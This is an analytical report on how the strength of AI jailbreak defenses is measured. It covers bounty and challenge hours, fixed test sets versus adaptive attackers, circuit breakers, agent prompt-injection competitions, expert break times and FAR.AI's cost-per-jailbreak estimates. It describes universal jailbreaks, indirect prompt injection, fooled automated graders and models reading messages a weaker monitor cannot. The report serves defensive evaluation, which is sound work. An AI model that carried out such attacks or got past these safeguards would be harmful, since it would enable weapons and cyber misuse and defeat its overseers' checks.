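The defense withstood either 3,700 or more than 10,000 hours of work for each universal jailbreak, depending on whose hours are included. Neither figure is ideal. The smaller one probably understates how hard the classifiers are to break, because it omits any skilled attackers who failed. The larger one includes thousands of curious visitors who spent less than half an hour each on average. The invited bounty had a better rule for this purpose, because it selected people by how much they had tried, not by whether they had succeeded. A similar rule for the challenge would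 probably have given a number between the two.

It is also unclear how much work came before the first full pass. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced on February 9 that someone had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Four days later, Anthropic gave the same figures as totals for the whole challenge. People presumably kept attacking after the first pass, so either the numbers are rough or the two counts cover different groups.

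Even a precise total would not show how long one attacker needs. The universal jailbreak came from the team of two, who could have worked at most 336 person-hours in seven days, even working around the clock. Most of the 3,700 hours came from people who didn't find one. In the later bounty, attackers whose jailbreaks got every question answered reported spending 27 hours on average. For a developer worried about a single determined person, the hours that successful attackers spent are more useful than the total, which is a better guide to what a large crowd will find.

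### When calendar time misleads

The prototype survived two months of the invited bounty, and the classifiers in the challenge survived five days before the first full pass. These durations alone don't show that the prototype was about twelve times as strong.

Most of this difference comes from the number of attackers. The invited bounty generated about 80 hours of work a day, if Anthropic's mean estimate is right. The challenge generated about 530 hours a day from the 339 people who passed at least one question, and more than 1,400 from all participants. At 530 hours a day, the challenge would have matched the invited bounty's total hours in nine days. The prototype withstood 4,720 person-hours without a universal jailbreak, while the challenge system had one within 3,700, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

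By the same arithmetic, the calendar time a single defense survives depends on how many hours attackers put in each day. Suppose they find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of work on average. That would take about a week at the challenge's pace, about a month and a half at the invited bounty's pace, and well over a year for one person working eight hours a day. The defense is equally strong in all three cases. A classifier on an obscure model could survive for years simply because few people want to break it.

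The number of attackers can also change during a test. Anthropic began offering prizes for the challenge on February 5, two days after it opened, and the first full pass came about three days later. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or kept existing ones trying, but Anthropic did not publish daily figures that would show this.

The survival time depends even more on the starting point. It is five days counting from the announcement or from the opening of the challenge, which happened on the same day, and about three days counting from the offer of prizes. Techzine reported that the invited bounty had been running since August, roughly six months before the first full pass. Other outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, attacked other prototypes, but without dates for their work, it is unclear whether they started earlier.

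Six months fairly describes how long the general method had faced outside attackers, but it is badly misleading as a survival time for the system in the challenge, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers in the meantime. The count should restart when a developer substantially changes a defense. This makes survival hard to measure on real products, where developers may update classifiers every few weeks and rarely announce it.

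### When hours and attempts mislead

Person-hours account for the number of attackers but treat everyone's time as equally valuable. In the challenge, the 13,621 people who passed no questions spent more than 6,000 hours on it, while the 339 who passed at least one spent about 3,700 hours and produced every full pass. If another 10,000 beginners had each tried for half an hour, the hours per universal jailbreak would have risen from about 10,000 to about 15,000 without any change to the classifiers.

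Selecting participants helps only a little. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score most applicants to the invited bounty on skill, effort and ethics, but the highest scorers, whom it admitted, still ranged from newcomers to full-time bug hunters. In a test of a later version of the classifiers, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic reports that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even a large number of hours from the bounty would not have shown that the classifiers could withstand those experts.

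Even among equally skilled people, one person spending 40 hours is much more likely to break a defense than 40 people spending one hour each. The one person learns what the classifiers block and can build on attacks that nearly worked, while the 40 will mostly try the same familiar tricks. Both count as at most 40 hours of exposure, so a challenge that attracts many people for a short time may accumulate a high total without testing the defense very deeply.

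Attempts are easier to count than hours because the developer's logs record every message, so no survey is needed. Anthropic uses attempts for its main comparisons between generations of classifiers because some systems faced much more red-teaming than others, which strongly affects the time to the first break. In the later bounty on the first generation, attackers sent 695,000 messages and found 13 jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, or about one jailbreak per 53,000 messages. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, or about one per 174,000 messages.

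However, a message can be anything from a greeting to the result of a week's work. Some attacks need a long conversation, so one serious attempt may count as dozens of messages. A script can send thousands of slight variations overnight. Anthropic also suspected that some people were using their free access for ordinary work, so it counted only messages from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked. Many genuine attempts could never have succeeded. In the sample from the invited bounty, 84% of prompts failed to get a harmful answer even from the model with no safety training, often because participants had changed the question so much to get it past the classifiers.

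Measuring survival in attempts can also rank defenses differently than measuring it in hours. Two of the systems that Anthropic built after the first generation had almost identical break rates per thousand messages, but attackers took longer on average to find breaks in one of them. Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers.

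## Fixed test sets, crowds of testers and attackers who adapt

How long a defense survives also depends on whether attackers can learn from their failures. Most published scores come from tests that don't allow this, such as the automated test in which Anthropic measured a drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. A low success rate on such a test is weak evidence of how long a defense will last once people start trying to break it.

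A fixed test set is a collection of attacks that people or programs wrote earlier, usually against other models. The developer runs them all against the new defense and reports the share that succeed, known as the attack success rate. The test is quick and cheap, and anyone with the same set can repeat it.

People competing for prizes write new attacks and adapt them to the model's responses, but they usually know little about how the defense works. The prizes also affect how they spend their time. If a competition pays people for each model they break, it makes more sense for them to move on from a model that is hard to break than to spend a week on it.

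An adaptive attacker studies a particular defense and changes the attack based on what the defense blocks. In the strictest tests, the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, because designs can leak and attackers can often work them out. The UK AI Security Institute had nearly this much knowledge when it attacked Anthropic's prototypes, since it could see the classifiers' scores.

### Lessons from image classifiers

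Researchers learned how much the tester matters by studying image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find these pictures with a program that calculates the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The program then uses the gradient to change the pixels in ways that make a wrong label more likely.

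In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defenses against adversarial examples. Nine of them claimed protection against an attacker with full access to the model, but without a mathematical guarantee. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), published that February, examined these nine defenses and reported bypassing seven. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the classifier correctly labeled between 0% and 9% of the altered pictures with six of the seven defenses, and 55% with the other. These figures exclude training on adversarial examples, which four of the papers had recommended combining with their defense.

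The seven defenses had looked strong because they disrupted the gradient, so the standard attack programs could no longer find pictures that fooled the classifier. The original tests had shown only that these programs failed. Such pictures still existed, and Athalye and his coauthors found them by modifying the programs.

The rules that followed require a defense to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Its designers should therefore try to break it themselves, using attacks built for it and assuming that the attacker knows how it works. These rules proved hard to follow. In a 2020 essay, *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini complained that top conferences were still accepting broken defenses. The defense papers he discusses argued at length that they had avoided the gradient problem, but none had. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of proper evaluation.

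Some defenses failed, but researchers got meaningful protection by generating fresh attacks at every step of training. This protection covered only the kinds of attack they had used.

### Twelve defenses for language models

The same problem recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Those papers had typically tested with fixed sets of old prompts or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, consider this testing worse than the practice in image recognition a decade earlier.

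Their study is strong evidence against the published scores, but it doesn't give survival times. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defense was to break. They also used different tests for different defenses, so their success rates don't show which of the 12 is strongest.

They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if someone can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary computing hardware for a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness. A developer worried about amateurs might still want a defense that fails it, because many amateurs wouldn't know how to run the attack. But the developer would need evidence of how well the defense holds up against amateurs, which neither the original scores nor this study provides.

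### Circuit breakers

One of the 12 defenses, a training method called circuit breakers, has faced all three kinds of tester. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted a defense that didn't depend on recognizing attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, they trained models on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals.

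The method compares the model's internal activity during training with that of the original model on the same text. For harmful text, it penalizes similarity, using the cosine of the angle between the two patterns of activity, treated as vectors. This penalty is 1 when the patterns point the same way, falls to 0 when they are unrelated (at right angles), and stays at 0 for wider angles. For ordinary text, the method penalizes the distance between the two patterns to preserve the model's normal behavior. During training, the weight on the first penalty falls by half, while the weight on the second rises from zero to the same level.

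When a model trained this way starts a harmful answer, it should produce nonsense or a refusal instead of continuing. The harmful answer itself triggers the mechanism, so in theory it shouldn't matter how the attacker obtained it. Zou and colleagues therefore called the method "attack-agnostic".

The researchers tested the defense on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, using nine types of known attack and one test without any attack. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. For Cygnet, a version that added other controls on internal activity, the average success rate was 0.8%. The rate was zero in every test except one, an attack that requires direct access to the numbers a model computes from its input. None of these attacks appeared in the training data, but the researchers had chosen the method's settings using fixed attacks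 from the same benchmark.

About two months later, human testers did much better. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack through an ordinary chat window in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes each. They got Cygnet to answer 70.4% of the requests. Successful attempts took an average of 16.5 minutes against Cygnet and 13.9 minutes against the basic version of circuit breakers. These averages exclude failures and are capped by the 30-minute limit, so they understate how long it takes to get a typical request answered.

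Li and colleagues advise against comparing their 70.4% directly with the results for known attacks, because they could not run those attacks on Cygnet themselves and because their testers could send several messages, while the known attacks used only one. Being able to send more messages seems to have mattered a great deal, since about 92% of the testers' successes across four defenses took more than one. Each success unblocked only one request, so the study doesn't show that anyone had a universal jailbreak.

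In September 2024, Gray Swan, which had developed Cygnet, held a public jailbreaking championship. Participants attacked 25 models without knowing which was which. According to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, a model counted as jailbroken once a participant got it to comply with three harmful requests, and the first person to jailbreak a model won $1,000, or $2,000 for any of the last five models. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts. Croft, a participant, writes in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* that nobody broke the three Cygnet models in the first 24 hours. Gray Swan then extended the event to a month, and by her account the models remained unbroken.

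The championship's rules probably explain much of why hundreds of people failed for a month where professionals had needed minutes. Croft says that participants had only one message per attempt, and that Gray Swan's filters removed some harmful answers before she could claim them. The professionals faced neither obstacle. The championship may also have used newer versions of Cygnet. Croft was a single, admiring participant, so her account is weaker evidence than a published log would be.

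In 2025, Nasr's team bypassed the basic version of circuit breakers on every request in its test. The method probably makes simple attacks harder, but neither the 3.8% nor the quiet month predicted how well it would work against attackers who could hold a conversation or adapt to the defense.

### Public competitions on agents

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger competition, the Agent Security Challenge, from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants attacked agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or an online shop. They could type their attacks to the agent, as in a jailbreak, or hide instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. The second method is called indirect prompt injection. Its victim is usually the agent's own user, so it isn't a jailbreak, but the attacker is still trying to make a model break its rules.

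*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with 22 anonymized models and 44 scenarios, which the organizers released in four weekly waves. Participants saw each agent's response immediately. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and experts from the UK and US institutes heard appeals. Gray Swan paid 161 people from a prize pool of $171,800, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first.

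Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every behavior the organizers targeted. The organizers report a higher average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts. The average was 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1% for indirect ones.

The paper's best-known finding, that most agents break their rules within 10 to 100 queries, comes from a test in which the organizers ran 4,700 selected attacks from the competition against 19 models. A single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all scenarios on most models. The range therefore applies to an attacker who already has the crowd's best attacks, and someone starting from nothing would presumably need more queries.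 The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

OpenAI's o3 entered the competition late, after participants had practiced on other models for weeks, and the organizers think this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Any new defense has the same disadvantage, because attackers start on release day with techniques that worked on earlier defenses.

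A second Gray Swan competition, with results published in March 2026, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from revealing this in its answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or once every 31 attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at one in 200 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one in 12.

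The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants were not running out of successful attacks. But they could reuse an attack with small changes, and a few people had a large influence on the results. The researchers identified five templates that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these came from one person each, including one that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Without that person, the crowd might have had noticeably fewer successes, and the models would have looked stronger.

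Competitors can be programs as well as people. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an open competition in March and April 2026 between 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all built on the same small OpenAI model. The organizers also ran a basic attacker against a basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never succeeded in three others. A defense's average score can therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the organizers choose.

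### Whether more capable models are harder to break

Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected models to become smart enough to recognize attempts to misuse them. If smarter models were naturally harder to jailbreak, developers could predict a defense's strength from the model's other test results.

The competitions offer little evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the Agent Security Challenge. The R² was 0.097, so a linear relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the differences in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues made the same comparison with their own data and found a correlation of -0.31 between capability and attack success, which corresponds to almost the same R². With only 13 models, a correlation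 at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship.

More capable models did slightly better in both results, and the trend is clearer among one company's models. Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the differences between companies are much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Davies and his institute attribute the large improvements they have seen to the effort developers put into their defenses. The institute adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitoring system can't read.

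GPQA is a crude measure of capability, and both competitions tested agents, not requests for help with weapons. Still, there is little reason to expect a model's safeguards to last longer just because the model is smarter.

### From a low score to a claim of robustness

When known attacks rarely get past their defense, developers often conclude that it is robust. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some easier to check than others.

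The grader has to recognize a successful attack. Automated graders are models too, and attackers can fool them, as some participants did in Anthropic's invited bounty. A grader that misses harmful answers would make the defense look better than it is. Developers can check for this by having people read a sample of the answers.

The attacks must also be strong enough to test the defense. A developer can check this by running them against the same model without the defense, but attacks that succeed there may still be too weak. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Opus would have scored perfectly on a test set made only from those attacks, although the crowd broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that broke Opus worked on the other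 models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

Another assumption is that the developer didn't fit the defense to the test. If the attacks are public, developers can train on them or adjust settings until the score improves. Nasr and colleagues report that defenses with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Keeping some attacks out of development helps, as OpenAI did with one attacking model when it trained Astra, but the held-out attacks may still resemble the ones used in training.

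The most doubtful assumption is that future attacks will resemble past ones. This is reasonable in most of machine learning. A program that reads handwritten addresses will be given much the same handwriting next year. Attackers, however, choose their inputs to suit the defense, and have no reason to keep using a prompt that it blocks. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks. Circuit breakers had a better answer than most defenses, because there was an explanation of why the type of attack shouldn't matter. The explanation was plausible, but people only found out that it was wrong, or at least incomplete, by attacking the method.

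Attackers can often get what they want even when the average success rate is low, because they can retry. If 1% of attempts succeed independently, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than this. One success may be enough if it produces a universal jailbreak, because the attacker can reuse and share it.

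### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests are still useful because they take very little effort to run and a high attack success rate shows conclusively that a defense is weak, even though a low rate proves little. The UK AI Security Institute reports that some recent systems fall to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find. Developers could have discovered these failures before release by trying the same jailbreaks. Even Nasr's team, which is very critical of fixed tests, considers withstanding automated attacks necessary for robustness, though not sufficient.

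Fixed tests also allow like-for-like comparisons. A developer that updates a classifier can run the same attacks on the old and new versions and see whether anything got worse. Crowds don't allow this, because two competitions would differ in their participants, prizes, rules and how much practice people had.

These comparisons work best when the attacks are recent and come from people. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models, the ranking stayed mostly the same. Claude models were still the strongest, and open models and Amazon's were generally among the weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed rank the most. It was by far the weakest in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and one of Amazon's models did worse on the fixed set. The older automated attacks were a poorer guide for circuit breakers. Cygnet resisted those attacks better than the basic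 circuit-breaker model did, but Li and colleagues' testers had more success against Cygnet.

Comparing an old model with a new one is riskier. The same 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google may well have improved its defenses, but the set included attacks developed against the older model and none developed against the newer one. Some of the difference would probably disappear if a crowd spent three weeks attacking Gemini 3 Pro.

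Gray Swan's answer is to hold new competitions regularly, with a stated aim of quarterly updates, and to withhold most of the attacks so that developers can't simply train against the test. But it gives each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models. If developers use these attacks to improve their defenses, their later scores on the same attacks will be less informative.

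## How much work a break takes

Skilled attackers have eventually broken almost every defense they seriously tried to break, so the effort they needed is probably the best measure for comparing defenses. The calendar time until a break depends on how many people are attacking, and a success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose. Effort is a closer measure of the resources an attacker would need, which is what a developer wants to know.

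The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI measures it by the dollars an attacker would pay to find one through automated trial and error. Each organization uses much the same attackers on every model it tests, unlike public competitions.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known comparison involves two leading AI systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. In both tests, the goal was to get help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system required a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work, or about 40 times as much effort by the institute's estimate.

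Both tests used experts and concerned biology, which is among the best-defended subjects, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute measured how often the systems complied with requests their developers had trained them to refuse. Compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have followed them.

The systems are anonymous and may come from different developers, so the gap could reflect a difference between two companies as much as progress over time. A more skilled tester or better access to one of the systems could also explain part of the gap.

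The two times also cover different work. The 10 minutes in the first test exclude the time someone else had spent discovering the technique the expert used, while the seven hours in the second test include the discovery. The gap therefore depends partly on whether each developer had blocked the attacks already in circulation. Anyone who learned the new technique from the second expert might also have broken the later system in minutes, so the seven hours apply only to the first person to break it.

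Luck also affects the comparison, since each figure comes from a single test. If the chance of success is the same in every minute of work, which is the simplest model of a search, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of such comparisons. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but the size of the true difference is very uncertain. Under the same model, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The interval would be narrower if real searches are less random than the model assumes, which is likely because some of the work is routine.

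Even two precise measurements wouldn't establish a trend. The institute has studied more than 30 systems and chose these two as an example of progress. It warns that progress on safeguards "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and subjects people measure. As of December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, including the one that took seven hours.

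### Developers, subjects and open weights

Some systems released at about the same time took very different amounts of work to break, from a basic public jailbreak to many hours by specialists. The institute points to differences in how much effort companies put into their defenses and in which systems they choose to give the best safeguards. A company can have one model that is hard to break and another that is easy, so a result for one model is weak evidence about its other products.

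The subject of the request can matter as much as the developer, as with the model that Davies's team took five hours to break on biology requests and ten minutes on others. The institute offers two explanations for such differences. Developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, to catch only one kind of misuse. Some kinds of misuse also resemble few legitimate requests, so developers can block them strictly without affecting many legitimate users.

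Coverage can also be uneven within a single subject. The institute found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. An attacker who needed only those answers would spend no time finding a jailbreak, even if a universal one for the same subject took an expert all day.

Open weights can greatly reduce the work. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. At that ratio, a seven-hour job would take 28 minutes. But the ratio depends on which closed model is used for comparison. The institute found that open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended closed models, but about as long as closed models from less careful developers. It also warns that some hosted services, such as those that let customers train their own version of a model, may be easier to attack than others.

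### Later tests on cyberattacks

More recently, the institute has mostly published times for jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

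The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

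| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before release in 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The later tests in the table are of cyber jailbreaks, which developers had defended against less well than biology jailbreaks in the institute's earlier testing. A cyber defense that takes six hours to break could therefore be a large improvement on earlier ones, so the table does not show that progress stopped at around seven hours.

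The attackers have probably improved as well. If experts can do more in an hour than they could a year ago, a defense has to get stronger just to keep the time to break at six hours. OpenAI says the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 have worked on many of its launches and carry their knowledge from one to the next. The institute's testers presumably benefit in the same way, especially after several rounds on one system, and the hours reported for a break don't account for this earlier learning.

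A jailbreak also seems to take longer to develop when it has to support a longer task. The institute spent extra days extending its Fable 5 jailbreak to multi-step work. Task length matters in cybersecurity, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need dozens to hundreds of turns with a model to gain much from it. OpenAI argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the work an attacker has to do rises exponentially.

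This is true only if a single blocked turn ruins the whole attempt. Suppose an attack takes 100 turns, and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If every block forces the attacker to start again, only about one attempt in 38,000 will succeed. If the attacker can rephrase the blocked turn and continue, the attack will take about 111 tries. Suspending accounts after repeated blocks would move attackers closer to having to start again each time. A universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long task spares them most of this work, which is why the institute's results on GPT-5.6 are worrying.

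OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried these jailbreaks at random would need, on average, about 12 tries to get a request past Astra's refusals and between two and three to get one past Sol's. That suggests more work for an unskilled attacker, but an expert would write new attacks, and there is no reliable way to convert a refusal rate into the hours this would take.

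### How FAR.AI priced jailbreaks

Expert testers are scarce, and their methods vary. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, uses an automated search that runs in much the same way on every model.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 based on what tends to work. The researchers used the same 1,500 on every model.

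The full test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested the combinations in stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject, and then on at least half of another 24. The researchers ran those that passed on all 72 requests and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

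| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost per universal jailbreak is what the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. On Grok, they found 63 at $58 each, for a total of about $3,700. These costs cover model use but not the work of collecting the techniques and building the software that combines them, so Timm and colleagues treat the figures as a way to compare models, not as the price an attacker without their tools would pay.

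The expert red-teamer's knowledge made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert and the random search found largely the same weak points. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five subjects, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93. A developer could therefore have found the same weak points without an expert, though an expert would break either model with less effort than the random search did.

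A universal jailbreak in this test needs to work in only one subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every subject. The technical results don't support this claim, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

They found none for biology on Gemini either. Developers have put a lot of effort into biology defenses, so these may be stronger, but errors by FAR.AI's automated graders could also be part of the reason. Compared with human judgments of 600 answers, the graders rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success. However, they missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If they missed 33% for every technique, one that got a harmful answer to every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the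 75% threshold. Ten combinations did pass in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so the miss rate can't be quite that uniform. Still, the test probably undercounts biology jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues don't think grading errors change the ranking of the models, and the gap between 385 jailbreaks and none is probably too large for such errors to explain. However, the human check covered older versions of the Claude and GPT models, and the 200 answers sampled from these contained no successful jailbreaks, so it couldn't show how often the graders would miss one on the best-defended models.

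### Estimating a cost when nothing broke

Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives no cost per jailbreak when none were found. To estimate that cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues modeled an attacker who wants one universal jailbreak and stops after finding it.

This attacker goes through the combinations in random order. Each one gets a quick check on eight requests, and the attacker drops it unless it works on at least half of them. Combinations that pass go through a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a technique that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. The expected cost is approximately:

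price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one proves universal × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose each request costs five cents, one combination in ten passes the quick check, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker reuses the first eight results in the longer test, so each combination takes 8 + (0.1 × 95) = 17.5 requests on average. Trying 50 combinations takes 875 requests and costs about $44. The correction raises this figure if the successful combinations are similar, because ten variations on one trick are a single weakness, which is harder to find than at least one of ten unrelated weaknesses.

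This method gives higher costs than the simple average. For cyber requests on Grok, the cost is $24 in the announcement but $206 under this method. The difference comes entirely from the method, so individual dollar figures deserve little weight. The ranking is more reliable, because Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, when the researchers varied the main assumptions one at a time.

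For models with no known universal jailbreak, the number of combinations an attacker would have to try is unknown. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate how common universal jailbreaks could be if a test of 1,000 combinations found none. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws would be (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If the share were higher, the test would probably have found at least one, so 0.3% is a reasonable upper limit. At that share, an attacker would try about 333 combinations on average before finding a universal one. The researchers multiply this number by the cost of testing each combination to get a lower limit of $14,200 on the expected cost.

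They say they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong even for someone using their method, because the calculation is for the average attacker. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries.

The limit also rises with the size of the test. If the researchers had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the limit would have been about ten times as high, although the models would be no harder to break. They report the same $14,200 for every model and subject where they found no working combination, even though developers charge different prices. Skipping the quick check makes Grok and Gemini about 5 to 11 times as expensive to break but leaves the $14,200 figure unchanged. It is therefore best to treat $14,200 as the limit of what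 this test could measure, not as an estimate of how strong Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is.

### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026, and none of the 1,500 combinations it tried was a universal jailbreak, although the UK institute had broken the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before release. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 when it tested that model about two months after its release.

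The most important difference is probably that only the institute's attackers adapted to the defense. FAR.AI left out methods that use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. Its attacks could include follow-up messages, but the researchers wrote these in advance. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. OpenAI had also spent heavily on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and strengthened GPT-5.6 against what it found, which would help most against similar attacks.

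Besides adaptation, the two tests differed in access, model version and tasks. The institute's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. FAR.AI had none of this access, and neither do real attackers. The institute attacked versions from before the release, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to its findings. FAR.AI attacked the released model, so some of the weaknesses the institute had used may have been gone by then. FAR.AI tested only chat, while the institute's jailbreaks also worked in long tasks with tools.

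Two further tests could help separate these explanations. FAR.AI could run its combinations on the versions the institute broke. If the combinations failed there too, OpenAI's later repairs would not explain the difference. The institute could also attack the released model from an ordinary account. If its experts still succeeded within hours, inside access would matter less than their ability to adapt.

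FAR.AI's result suggests that someone who combines public techniques without adjusting them to the model will probably fail against GPT-5.6 Sol, but will do much better against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The institute's result shows that experts with inside information could break the cyber safeguards of pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 very quickly. For now, neither result measures how long an expert with an ordinary account would need to break the released model, which is probably what most people want to know when they ask how strong it is.

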